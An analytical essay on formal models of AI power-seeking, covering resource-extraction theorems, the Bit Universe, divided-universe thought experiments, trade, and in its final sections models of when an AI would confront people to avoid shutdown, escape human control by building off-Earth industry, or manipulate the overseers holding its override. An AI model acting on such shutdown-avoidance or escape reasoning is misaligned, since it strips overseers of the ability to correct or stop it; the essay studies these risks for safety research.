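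| Assumptions | Probability that a random agent chooses the veto branch |
| --- | --- |
| Tarsney's conditions | Anywhere between 0 and 1 |
| Independent normal values, with the same three outcomes in both branches | 68% |
| Independent normal values, with separate worlds for every plan | 52% |

When both branches lead to the same three outcomes, the veto is better if the middle outcome's utility is more than a third of the way from the worst to the best. Most agents whose utilities are independent and normally distributed meet this condition. When every plan leads to its own worlds, as in a grand world decision, the agent compares three veto plans with three boost plans. The veto plans leave slightly less to chance, which gives them a small advantage.

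Both models predict the same choice if the boost branch also lets the agent use a veto. That branch then contains everything in the veto branch, so in Tarsney's model it is never worse, and a random agent is more likely to choose it whatever the distribution. In a grand world decision, the larger branch has six plans and the smaller has three, so about two-thirds of agents choose the larger one. The rest choose the smaller branch, even though the larger one offers the same vetoes, because they can value a veto differently depending on which branch led to it.

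## Regions and resources: when taking from a place pays

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the world into regions to study why an agent might, for example, take timber from a forest and use it somewhere else. Markov models and decision trees can't show that an agent has reason to do this, because they don't divide the world into parts. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to test the reassuring idea that a powerful AI system whose goal has nothing to do with people might ignore the places where people live.

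The argument deals with one utility function at a time instead of counting goals. It concerns a region whose state makes no difference to that utility function. What the best plans do there depends mainly on whether actions in the region yield more resources than they use up, and whether the agent can use the surplus elsewhere.

### Regions joined by a pool of resources

Suppose an agent wants chairs, and its world has two regions, a workshop and a forest. At each time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. A region's next state depends only on its current state and the action chosen there, so cutting down a tree changes the forest but not the workshop.

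The agent also has a pool of resources, which it can allocate among the regions at each step. What it allocates to a region determines which actions it can take there. For example, it can make a chair only if it allocates timber to the workshop. Each action returns some resources to the pool, which may be more or less than the agent put in. Anything the agent didn't allocate stays in the pool. The agent can always halt, because halting requires no resources.

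A resource can be almost anything that makes further actions possible. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include technology, such as a machine that turns one resource into another. They also suggest representing distant places by giving the agent's actions there no effect until it has spent whatever the journey requires.

The agent's utility is additive. Each region i has its own utility function Uᵢ, and the total for regions in states s₁, …, sₙ is

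U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Only the final state counts, so the agent is indifferent to how long a plan takes and what happens along the way. Even an agent that valued the forest would lose nothing by felling every tree, as long as it grew them all back before the end.

The proofs rely on the fact that regions can affect each other only through the pool. This lets us replace the agent's plan for the forest without changing anything in the workshop, as long as the pool still contains what the workshop needs at each step.

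### Cheap and free lunches

The theorems use five terms, which the forest can illustrate.

| Term | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Indifferent to a region | The region's utility function has the same value in every state | The agent wants chairs and nothing else, so it is indifferent to the forest |
| Null action | An action that produces no new resources | Walking through the forest |
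| Cheap lunch | A plan for one region in which every action returns all the resources put into it, and at least one produces something new | Felling trees with an axe that never wears out |
| Free lunch | A cheap lunch that requires no resources to begin with | Gathering fallen branches by hand |
| Compatible with a plan | Using only resources that the plan allocates to this region or leaves idle | Felling trees while the workshop doesn't need the axe |

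The definition of a cheap lunch requires every single action to return the resources that went into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mean the term to cover actions that eventually recover what they use, such as building solar panels, which use up energy at first and return it later. But under the definition, solar panels qualify only if one time step is long enough to include that return. A chainsaw that burns a litre of petrol to produce a ton of timber doesn't qualify, because it doesn't return the petrol.

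### Some optimal plans, or all of them

Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region. If the region contains a cheap lunch compatible with some optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes a non-null action there.

The proof starts with an optimal plan. If the plan includes a non-null action in the region, the claim holds. If it doesn't, the agent can replace its actions there with the cheap lunch. The old actions in the region added nothing to the pool, and the new ones return everything they take from it, so at every step the pool contains at least what it did under the old plan. The agent can therefore carry out the rest of its plan unchanged, and every other region ends in the same state. The agent is indifferent to the one region that may end differently, so the new plan has the same utility as the old one and is also optimal.

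A free lunch borrows no resources, so it is compatible with every plan. The conclusion therefore holds for every utility function that is indifferent to the region.

This is a weak conclusion, because the plan that left the region alone is still optimal too. If the workshop already has all the timber it can use, felling more trees makes no difference, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to do it. Theorem 1 shows only that the agent might take actions that increase its resources, while Benson-Tilsen and Soares say in their informal summary that it will take any such action "unless it has a specific incentive" to avoid it.

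Theorem 2 gives conditions under which leaving the region alone is not optimal. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose a cheap lunch in the region supplies what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere worth v, where v is greater than u. If the agent is indifferent to the region, every optimal plan then includes a non-null action there.

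The proof compares a plan that has only null actions in the region with a plan that includes the cheap lunch. The first plan gets no new resources from the region, so the agent could have taken the same actions elsewhere without it, and those actions are worth at most u. The second plan is worth v elsewhere. The region itself adds the same constant to both totals, so the second plan has the higher total because v is greater than u.

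Only the proof of theorem 1 relies on the lunch being cheap. Theorem 2 requires only a feasible plan that takes resources from the region and ends with more than u elsewhere, even if it uses up petrol on the way. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper*, gives the result in roughly this broader form. It describes capable agents as nearly always trying to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided the resources are useful enough to outweigh what is used up in extracting them.

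Theorem 3 extends the result to agents that do care about the region. Let Δ be the difference in utility between the region's best state and its worst. If v is greater than u + Δ, every optimal plan still includes a non-null action in the region. The proof assumes the worst for the plan that takes resources and the best for the plan that doesn't:

taking ≥ v + (worst state) > u + Δ + (worst state) = u + (best state) ≥ leaving alone

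Taking resources from a region benefits the agent overall if its gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, the most it could lose in the region. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. Taking resources seldom turns a region from its best possible state into its worst, so an agent may interfere even when its gain is well below Δ.

### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. Both 0 and 1 are ordered states that hold energy, while X is disordered. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also spend one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible at the end, and it may value 1s in some regions more than in others.

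In this example, two regions have four bits each. Region A starts with four 0s, and each 1 there is worth 1 to the agent. Region H starts with four 1s, each worth w. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent leaves H alone, its best option is to burn two of the bits in A and use the energy to flip the other two, for a total of 2 + 4w. If it burns all four bits in H, it can flip all four in A, for a total of 4. It can also burn two bits in H and one in A, which provides enough energy for three flips.

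| Bits burned in H | 1s in A at the end | Total | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 2 + 4w | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 + 2w | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Burning one bit in H produces no more 1s in A than burning none, and burning three produces no more than burning two, because each extra 1 in A requires two units of energy. One unit replaces the energy of a bit that the agent would otherwise burn in A, and the other flips that bit. The agent therefore burns all of H when w is below 1/2 and spares all of it when w is above 1/2.

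Theorem 3 gives the same threshold here. The plan that takes from H is worth 4 outside H, the best plan without H is worth 2, and the most the agent could care about H is 4w. The condition is 4 > 2 + 4w, or w < 1/2.

The match is a coincidence of these starting conditions. Suppose A starts with three 1s and one 0. Without H, the agent can end with three 1s in A, since burning a 1 to flip the 0 gains nothing. With one unit of energy from H, it can end with four. The condition in theorem 3 becomes 4 > 3 + 4w, which guarantees interference only when w is below 1/4. But burning one bit in H gives 4 + 3w and leaving it alone gives 3 + 4w, so the agent takes the bit whenever w is below 1. For w between 1/4 and 1, the agent therefore interferes even though the theorem doesn't apply. When it interferes and w is above 0, it takes just one bit and leaves the other three.

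If the agent is indifferent to H, it keeps burning bits there as long as the energy has any use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that when the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as H has bits, every optimal plan burns all the bits in H or all but one. If two were left, the agent could burn one and use the energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. If no 0s remained elsewhere, the agent must have burned some bit outside H that it could have kept, and burning the two bits in H would have supplied enough energy to keep that bit and set it to 1.

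### Caring about the wrong thing

A high enough w stops the agent from burning H's 1s, but it doesn't protect people in H who want some of the bits to be 0. Suppose they want two 1s and two 0s, which H already has. Region A starts with four 1s, so the agent has nothing to improve there.

An agent with w = 0 has no reason to touch H, but it also loses nothing by burning it. An agent with a small positive w burns one of the 0s and uses the energy to flip the other, which leaves H with three 1s and one X and raises the agent's total from 4 + 2w to 4 + 3w. The agent that cares about H therefore always destroys the pattern the inhabitants want, while the indifferent agent might leave it intact.

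Raising w doesn't preserve the inhabitants' pattern. At w = 3, the agent now burns two bits in A and uses the energy to flip both of H's 0s, which erases the pattern and gives a total of 2 + 12 = 14. Burning one of H's 0s to flip the other would give only 13.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that whenever w is above 0, every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in H. If two remained, the agent could burn one and use the energy to flip the other. They conclude that such an agent either uses a region for its resources or remakes it according to its own values, and that neither is likely to suit the people who live there.

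The second half of that conclusion depends on an assumption about goals, that the agent's values differ from the inhabitants'. We can roughly gauge how strong this assumption is by drawing the agent's values for H at random, as in the earlier counting arguments. H has four bits with three possible states each, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. If the agent values all of them differently and has plenty of spare energy, H's present state is the agent's favourite in only one of every 81 rankings.

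The plan for w = 3 also shows that the theorems don't cover exactly what the inhabitants would care about. Flipping a bit uses up energy and produces none, so it is a null action. The agent takes no resources from H, yet it ruins H for its inhabitants. An agent could likewise dump waste in a forest or clear it for the view without taking any timber. Conversely, gathering fallen branches is a non-null action that might bother nobody. Proving that an agent takes only null actions in a region would therefore not prove that the region is safe from it.

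What the agent can burn makes a large difference. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) describes a Bit Universe in which the agent can burn only 1s, and in which utility is added up over all time steps instead of counted only in the final state. If we change just the burning rule, an agent with w no higher than 1 can't improve on leaving H with its two 1s and two 0s, because it would have to destroy one 1 for each 0 it flipped. In the original version, the agent remakes H because it can get energy by burning bits in the state it considers worthless.

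### Objections to the model's boundaries and its ideal agent

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real physics has no sharp boundaries between regions. Neighbouring places affect each other directly through smoke, heat, noise or disease, as well as through what an agent carries between them. The proof of theorem 1 fails if, for example, felling the forest floods the workshop, because the agent then cannot change its plan for one region without changing the outcome in the other.

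Direct effects can keep the agent from exploiting a region, as caring about the region would. Suppose the agent is indifferent to H in the four-bit example, but the smoke from each bit it burns there does damage in A worth d. Burning all of H then gives 4 − 4d, and leaving it alone gives 2. The agent spares H when d is above 1/2, the same threshold as when it valued each 1 in H. But the inhabitants of H could also send smoke into A, which would give the agent a reason to interfere that has nothing to do with resources. Removing the boundaries from the model therefore makes it less certain both when the agent will interfere with a region and when it will leave one alone.

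A related restriction is that utility must be additive, meaning a sum of separate terms for each region. This excludes goals such as wanting A and H to match, or valuing chairs only while the forest is standing. Additivity is one of the substantial assumptions behind Tarsney's complaint that the model gives limited support to a general thesis.

The model also places the agent outside its world, with no body in any region, so nothing that happens in a region can damage the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing death as a state after which the agent's actions have no effect, and extra computing power by letting the agent act more often. They call both devices somewhat ad hoc. The model includes other agents only as part of how a region changes, so the agent must be able to predict how they will respond to its actions.

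Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that these simplifications matter most in combination. The agent in the model knows everything about its world, doesn't depend on any part of it, and has resources that never decay. A real AI system would run on hardware that breaks down, and would rely on power plants, chip factories and repair crews that it only partly understood. If it misjudged what it depended on, it might destroy something it needed. Neyer concludes that such a system could end up "extremely gentle", and that supporting the agents around it might be a convergent goal that the model leaves out.

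In the comments, the AI researcher Richard Ngo accepts this as a good argument against suddenly killing everyone, but not against gradually replacing human workers with machines. Donald Hobson, another commenter, expects a capable system would soon stop depending on human-made chips and human-run power stations. Hobson also finds it odd that Neyer's system would trust people with quite different goals but fear its own copies.

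The model can represent part of Neyer's argument. A power plant can be a region that yields energy only while its workers are there, and an optimal agent would then keep them there. Agents in the model, however, know which regions are like this. An agent that didn't know would have a reason for caution, but only to the extent that it depended on such regions, and that reason would weaken as it learned more or built substitutes.

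Neyer also challenges the claim in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that resources "are never detrimental". This is true in the model, where the agent can leave anything it doesn't need in the pool without penalty, but real possessions need monitoring and maintenance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore treats the value of extra resources as conditional on the system and its operating constraints. As with Bostrom's 32 paperclips, this upkeep gives an agent a reason to stop acquiring more, but the first units may still be well worth taking.

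Finally, the agent always finds the best of all feasible plans, which no real system could do in a complicated world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that if the best plan involves stripping a region, a powerful enough system that only approximates that plan would probably strip it too, provided it could work out how. They accept that the model can't be used to predict how capable a particular system must be before it would begin to do this. They also think that modelling limited agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power, which is of no use to an agent that already computes everything.

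### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad raises a different objection in a working paper. He accepts that the theorems are true but argues that they don't support the conclusion people fear. The first two theorems show that agents who care nothing about a region will use it when that is useful. Thorstad finds this plausible but not very novel, and compares it to grinding his coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. But the argument that AI systems threaten humanity is supposed to cover many kinds of agents, including ones that care about people.

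Theorem 3 covers some of those agents, but Thorstad points out that it is a result about trade-offs. Nearly everyone sometimes moves resources from one place to another where they will do more good, and often they should. So the theorem doesn't establish that agents would go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad is right, because all three theorems are about whether a plan contains at least one non-null action, and the agent in the example with three 1s in A needed only one.

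Thorstad also objects that the model takes the weight on the human region as given, when designers choose such weights and could easily choose a large one. The agent would then move resources into the human region instead of out of it. In the four-bit example, any weight w above 1/2 protects a region whose inhabitants want only 1s, but no w is large enough to protect inhabitants who want some 0s. The hard part is therefore finding a utility function for the region that matches what its inhabitants want. The theorems don't show that designers will fail at this, and Thorstad is right that anyone who thinks they will needs a separate argument.

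He suggests several other fixes, some from moral philosophy and decision theory. An agent could have a limit on its utility, an aversion to risk, or constraints on its actions that hold whatever the benefits. It could also estimate the probability γ that people would judge an action not to be catastrophic, and multiply the action's utility by γ.

Multiplying by γ would protect H in some cases. Suppose the agent is indifferent to H in the four-bit example, and γ is 0.4 for any plan that burns bits there and 1 for leaving it alone. Burning all of H then scores 1.6 instead of 4, while leaving it alone still scores 2. But the result depends on the zero point of the utility scale. If we subtract 5 from every outcome, which makes no difference to an ordinary agent, burning H is worth −1 and leaving it alone −3. The low γ then raises the score for burning H from −1 to −0.4, and the agent burns it.

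Thorstad's alternative is to have the agent ignore any action whose γ falls below some threshold, which avoids this problem because it doesn't multiply utilities. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent in the example could not consider burning H. Its safety would then depend on how well it estimated γ. MIRI's announcement also mentions building capable agents that violate the model's assumptions, as an alternative or a supplement to giving them human values. An agent with Thorstad's threshold would violate them because it would no longer choose the best of all feasible plans.

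## When an optimiser has no reason to interfere with another party's domain

Turner describes a thought experiment in which an AI system has no reason to seek power over people, however capable it is and whatever its goal. People choose the system's utility function, and the system then starts work in one half of a universe that has split in two, with the people in the other half. From then on, neither half can affect the other. The thought experiment shows that the danger from power-seeking depends on the environment as well as on the agent.

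### A world in two halves

Suppose the system's utility is additive, with one term for each half. Its expected utility from an action a is then

(expected utility of the left half) + (expected utility of the right half, given a)

Nothing the system does can change the left half, so the first term is the same for every action. It therefore doesn't affect which action is best, however good or bad the left half is by the system's standards. For example, suppose the system has two plans for its own half, worth 3 and 5. If it expects the left half to be worth 100, the totals are 103 and 105, and if it expects −100, they are −97 and −95. The second plan is better by 2 in both cases.

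Without additivity, the left half could affect the system's choice, but separation would still prevent the system from interfering there. For example, a system that wanted the two halves to match would plan its own half around its beliefs about the left half.

Much of the work of making AI safe would remain. People would still care what happened in the right half, but human values are complicated and hard to write down. If people gave the system a rough stand-in for what they wanted, it would optimise the stand-in. A system that learned its goal through training in the right half might also end up with a different goal from the one its designers intended.

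Ofer objected that a system alone in its half would still have reasons to preserve itself, improve its technology and acquire resources, all of which are on Bostrom's list. Turner agreed, but said the example was aimed at the quicker inference that if instrumental convergence holds and people exist, people get hurt. Turner thinks this inference usually holds, but not in every environment. Another reader pointed out that the split rules out many promising approaches to alignment, because people couldn't watch the system and correct it. Turner replied that the example wasn't meant as a good setting for alignment work.

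A third reader asked how people could get any utility from a place they would never observe. Turner answered that they could predict how the right half would turn out from their beliefs about how it began and how it would develop. Someone can prefer starting a universe full of flourishing to starting one full of suffering without ever seeing either. The reader still doubted that the split lowered the stakes, because a badly chosen goal would ruin just as much of the right half. That seems correct, but the people in the left half would still be alive. Turner also concedes that the system could simulate people on its own computers and mistreat them, which no barrier between the halves would prevent.

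### Being unable, having no incentive, and having an incentive not to

In the divided universe, the system cannot interfere. An agent that can interfere may still have no incentive to do so, but it may have no incentive to hold back either.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) separates ability from incentive by drawing a decision as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable X only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision to X and from X to its utility. In the paper's example, a system chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence what the user clicks on, so the system may gain by making the user more emotional and therefore more predictable.

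Either of two changes would remove the system's reason to manipulate the user's opinions. One is to make it impossible for the posts to affect those opinions. The other is to reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences. In the second case, the posts could still change the user's opinions, but this would not increase the system's reward.

This second remedy doesn't stop the system from changing opinions by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy might affect a variable in a particular way even when the variable has no influence on utility. A factory owner who is indifferent to a village downwind has no incentive to fill it with smoke, but will still do so if the cheapest furnace is a smoky one.

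An incentive not to interfere is different from having no incentive to interfere. If the owner paid a fine for each day of smoke, a cleaner furnace might be worth buying. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops a training method that removes incentives to control delicate parts of the world, and distinguishes this from making an agent avoid any influence on those parts or keep them constant. An agent rewarded for keeping a village constant would have a reason to stop the villagers from rebuilding it.

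An optimiser's indifference to another party's domain gives that party weak protection, because when two plans are equally good, an optimal agent may follow either. HexHex, a program trained to play the board game Hex, is a harmless example. Its training rewarded it only for winning, and in games it was sure to win, it didn't choose the quickest win.

### The conditions, and the price of entry

For an agent that considers only what its actions cause, being unable to affect a domain is enough to rule out any reason to interfere there. An agent that can affect the domain has no such reason if three other conditions all hold:

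- It has no stake in the domain's state.
- It can't gain from the domain's resources, after allowing for what it uses up to get them.
- The other party poses no threat to it, and can't switch it off, overrule it or take what it is using.

If the agent also gives weight to non-causal links, it may have further reasons to act, even in the divided universe.

In the earlier examples, an agent whose stake in region H differs from the inhabitants' own may remake H, and an agent with no stake in H may still burn it for energy. Even in the second case, H lies on what Everitt and colleagues would call a chain from the agent's decision to its utility.

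A barrier can protect H if reaching H's resources takes too much energy. Entering a region takes no energy in the published Bit Universe, but we can extend the four-bit example so that entering H uses up c units. Region A again starts with four 0s, and the agent is indifferent to H. The agent starts with no energy, so it has to burn c bits in A to enter H, and those bits can never become 1s.

Once inside H, the agent can burn all four bits there, which is enough to flip the 4 − c bits left in A. Entering gives a total of 4 − c, and staying out gives 2. The agent enters if c is below 2. If c is above 2, it stays out, even though nothing in its goal protects H. If c is exactly 2, both plans are equally good.

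The threshold depends on how much energy the agent already has. Suppose it starts with two units. Staying out now gives 3. If c is 2, it can enter without burning anything in A and then flip all four bits, for a total of 4. It enters whenever c is below 3. An agent with more energy can cross the same barrier while sacrificing less of its goal.

### Plenty of resources elsewhere

In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) gives a reason to expect AI systems to leave people alone. People can live only in a thin shell of oxygen around one small planet, while AI systems will have the whole universe to expand into. Tipler expects them to leave Earth "and never look back", much as most of humanity left the East African Rift Valley.

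Whether abundance has this effect depends on how much the agent can use. Suppose we add an uninhabited region to the four-bit example, with four bits that the agent can burn without using energy to enter. These bits supply enough energy to flip everything in A, so the agent has no reason to enter H. If c is 4 or less, it also has no reason to stay out, because it could use the uninhabited region's energy to enter H and replace that energy with H's.

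Now suppose there are 250 regions like A and 150 uninhabited ones. The uninhabited regions supply 600 units of energy, which isn't enough to flip 1,000 bits. Without H, the agent does best by burning another 200 bits in the regions it cares about, which leaves it with 800 bits set to 1. If entering H takes two units, the agent gains two units overall and ends with 801. It therefore has a reason to enter H, even though H's four bits are a tiny part of the energy available.

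Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler in the same way. An agent can take resources from both Earth and the asteroids, so whether it should strip Earth depends on whether doing so would use up more than it yielded, not on whether the asteroids are richer. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Burning all the living matter would therefore yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same land, so an agent with long-term plans would gain much more from the sunlight.

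Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also works on AI risk, applies this reasoning to a system that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. Seen from the Sun, Earth covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sky, so leaving a gap to let sunlight reach Earth would reduce the energy the system collects by that fraction. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Being able to afford the $77 doesn't give Arnault a reason to pay it.

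In comments on the essay, critics replied that Arnault has given large sums to charity. Yudkowsky's supporters answered that Arnault chooses the causes, and that a particular stranger shouldn't expect a cheque. Both replies concern what a rich agent cares about. Yudkowsky concludes only that the size of the solar system won't save people from an agent that doesn't care about them at all, and this seems right.

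### How small a stake would be enough

Earth's small share of the available resources also means that a very slight preference for people's survival could save them. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a system "truly indifferent to humanity" would harvest the Sun and the biosphere alike. The researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that killing everyone would increase the system's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even tiny preferences for or against people's survival would matter more than the resources. He adds that human societies spend more than a trillionth of their resources on many minor concerns, including the treatment of fictional characters.

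Christiano thinks keeping Earth habitable would mainly delay an AI system's expansion, perhaps by about a month, because the system would have to avoid the rapid industrial growth that would wreck the climate. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly estimates that it would probably take less than a month and well under a billionth of the resources that AI systems could eventually reach. It adds that a very slight preference for keeping people alive might not save Earth as people know it. A system could boil the oceans and keep people alive in a shelter, or preserve only digital copies of their brains, while giving up perhaps a thousandth as much.

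Redwood Research also describes when a slight preference would fail. A very impatient system might count a month's delay as a serious loss. Several systems racing for territory might each lose a large share by slowing down. A system might also never get round to something it cares about so little, as often happens with people and organisations. The notes give about an 85 per cent chance that systems which had seized power would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. These are rough guesses, and one reader put the chance that such systems would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15 per cent.

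Soares thinks that making a system care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. He thinks it moderately likely that a system would care a little about something resembling humanity, but expects it to build an improved imitation instead of keeping the original humans. As with the four-bit agent that put a small positive weight on H, caring slightly protects the inhabitants only if the system cares about what they want.

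### Trade instead of seizure

Trade gives an agent a reason to leave a domain intact even if the agent doesn't care what state the domain is in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss two authors who expect this to make powerful systems behave well. J. Storrs Hall argues that such systems would act ethically to benefit from trade, and Mark Waser argues that cooperation is itself a convergent instrumental goal.

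Hall's argument rests on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Suppose a machine can make ten chips or ten solar panels in an hour, and a person can make one chip or two panels. If the person makes two panels and sells them to the machine for one and a half chips, each is better off by half a chip. The person could have made only one chip in that time, and the machine would have had to give up making two chips to make the panels itself.

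This calculation compares trading only with not trading. It assumes that both parties keep what they have, so it leaves out the option of taking the other party's resources. If the land that feeds the person could power a second machine making ten chips an hour, the first machine would gain far more from the land than from the trade. Yudkowsky makes the same objection, and gives the example of horses, which people sent to glue factories once cars could do their work.

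We can add trade to the four-bit example by letting H's inhabitants burn two of their own bits and give the agent the energy in return for a design, which the agent loses nothing by sharing. With those two units of energy, the agent can finish with three 1s in A.

| Cost of entering H | Enter and burn everything | Stay out, no trade | Stay out and trade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
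| 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The agent strictly prefers to stay out only if entry costs more than 2 without trade, or more than 1 with it. Accepting the payment and then entering anyway does no better than trading if c is 1 or more, because H has only two bits left. Trade therefore strengthens an existing barrier but can't replace one, since the agent still takes everything if entry is free.

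Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach this conclusion for their general model, in which agents trade only when trade gets them more than force would. They grant that as long as a machine isn't much more powerful than humanity, trade may well be its easiest way to get resources from people.

Matthew Barnett, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, argues that seizure may stay difficult and risky. People would resist, laws and institutions would get in the way, and other AI systems might stop trusting one that preyed on its trading partners. Even small drawbacks would be enough to deter an AI, because it would gain so little from killing people. The United States could easily occupy Costa Rica, but it would gain too little to make the effort worthwhile. Other commenters replied that a system with advanced nanotechnology could kill everyone before anyone could fight back, so c would be close to zero. Both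 sides accept that the agent compares seizure with its alternatives. They disagree about the size of c, which depends on technology and on whether other powerful agents are watching.

### When the other party can switch the agent off

An agent may also have a reason to interfere with a domain that contains nothing it wants. For example, Soares argues that people who have built one superintelligent system could build another, which might threaten the first. Christiano answers that a very powerful system could protect itself with a trivial share of its resources. The threat would then give it a reason to guard against people, but not necessarily to kill them.

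Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models a system that people may shut down. It earns a reward of r at each step while it runs, and has a probability p of being shut down permanently at each step. It can instead confront people, which costs C and the reward for that step but removes the risk for ever. With a discount rate of γ, the two plans are worth

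cooperating: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

confronting: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

Confrontation is worthwhile if C is less than the difference between the two values when C is 0. The table gives this threshold in steps of reward.

| Discount rate | Chance of shutdown per step | Confrontation pays if it costs less than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1% | never pays |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.99 | 0 | never pays |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
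| 0.99 | 1% | 48.7 |

A far-sighted system will accept a large loss to remove even a small risk, but it has no reason to confront anyone if there is no risk. The thresholds are too high for most realistic cases, because Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, a system in the last row would need a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if confrontation had no other downside.

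If people see that a system would lose nothing by confronting them, they have a reason to shut it down first, which raises p and gives the system a stronger reason to confront them. Saklakov argues that a stable peace is possible only if the system would do strictly worse by confronting people than by cooperating. Being indifferent between the two is not enough.

### Leaving Earth as a way out

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, argues that this choice between cooperation and confrontation leaves out an alternative. A system could cooperate with people while it builds an industrial base away from Earth, perhaps on Mars. At first it would depend on Earth for precision parts and tools, and a conflict would cut off that supply. As its own industry grew, people would become less able to shut it down, so it would escape their control without having to defeat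 them.

Potapov's argument is qualitative, but a small change to Saklakov's model can test it. Suppose the discount rate is 0.99 and the chance of shutdown is 1 per cent per step until the system becomes independent, and 0 afterwards. If independence takes 50 steps, the largest loss from conflict at which confrontation is still worthwhile falls from 48.7 to 30.5. If it takes 10 steps, the threshold falls to 8.1. A route to independence therefore weakens the reason to fight, especially if it is quick. Greater losses from conflict during the dependent period would weaken it further.

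The way out removes only the reason to interfere that comes from the threat of shutdown. Potapov suggests that an independent system would also have little need for Earth's resources, but this repeats Tipler's argument and has the same answer. A system with a large industrial base in space could still gain from Earth's energy if entry took few resources, and its base would make entry easier. Potapov recognises that a system might turn on people later, and says that the terms of coexistence would then depend on alignment. Trust is also a problem at the start, because people may be unable to promise continued cooperation credibly, and the system may be unable to show that it won't exploit them.

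### Human override as a cost for any goal

Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that the possibility of human override lowers the expected success of almost any goal. The reduction is the chance v that people step in, multiplied by the loss L when they do. Suppose an agent would score 100 without interference, but there is a 10 per cent chance of an override that would lower its score by 40. Its expected score is then 96. Making the override less likely could raise that by up to 4, whether the agent's goal is to make paperclips or to prove theorems.

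This applies only if the goal takes time, the agent has to keep running to achieve it, and the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. Clark accepts that the claim is nearly true by definition once these conditions hold. If the agent expects its overseers to catch mistakes, the result can reverse. In the example, oversight that saved the agent 5 on average by catching errors would be worth more to it than the 4 it lost to unwelcome overrides. An agent that is unsure of its goal may also want people to be able to stop it, because it could learn something from their decision about what it should be doing.

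An agent that wants to reduce the risk of override can make itself indispensable, influence the people in charge, remove them, or comply so that they have less reason to step in. Each option has its own drawbacks, and its benefit is at most the expected loss it prevents. If people would hardly ever use their override, the agent gains little by reducing the risk further, and compliance is the best response. Clark therefore describes the result as an incentive, not a prediction of what a system will do.

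Giving the agent a stake in people's welfare removes only some of these options. An agent whose goal is human welfare would defeat its own purpose by destroying humanity, but it could still gain by manipulating the people who hold the override. Suppose the agent maximises total welfare in a population of 8 billion, 1,000 of whom are overseers, and everyone starts with equal welfare. Even if manipulation reduced the overseers' welfare to zero, the total would fall by only one part in 8 million, so a very small improvement elsewhere could outweigh the loss.

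Clark describes two kinds of welfare goal that would give an agent an incentive to leave people in control, which concern for their comfort or health alone would not. One forbids manipulating overseers, whatever the benefits. The other counts living under an unaccountable power as a harm to everyone, so the loss grows with the whole population and not just with the number of overseers.

### Links that are not causal

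Turner's argument about the divided universe assumes causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its actions cause. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its actions indicate about the rest of the world. If the left half contains an agent that reasons in much the same way as the system, the system's choice is evidence of what that agent will choose, even though neither can affect the other.

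Suppose each of two such agents can give up 1 unit of utility to make something in its own half that the other values at 3. Let q be the probability that both make the same choice. For an agent that reasons evidentially, giving is worth 3q − 1 and keeping the unit is worth 3(1 − q), so it gives if q is above two-thirds. An agent that reasons causally never gives, because its gift can't cause the other agent to give. The left half no longer adds a constant to the evidential agent's expected utility, because the amount it expects from that half depends on whether it gives.

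Caspar Oesterheld developed this idea in 2017 as a basis for cooperation between distant agents, and *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) draws on that work. Christiano thinks it could give a system enough reason to spare people if doing so used a billionth of its resources, since agents elsewhere may care about civilisations like humanity and respond to similar reasoning. Soares replied that the idea had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

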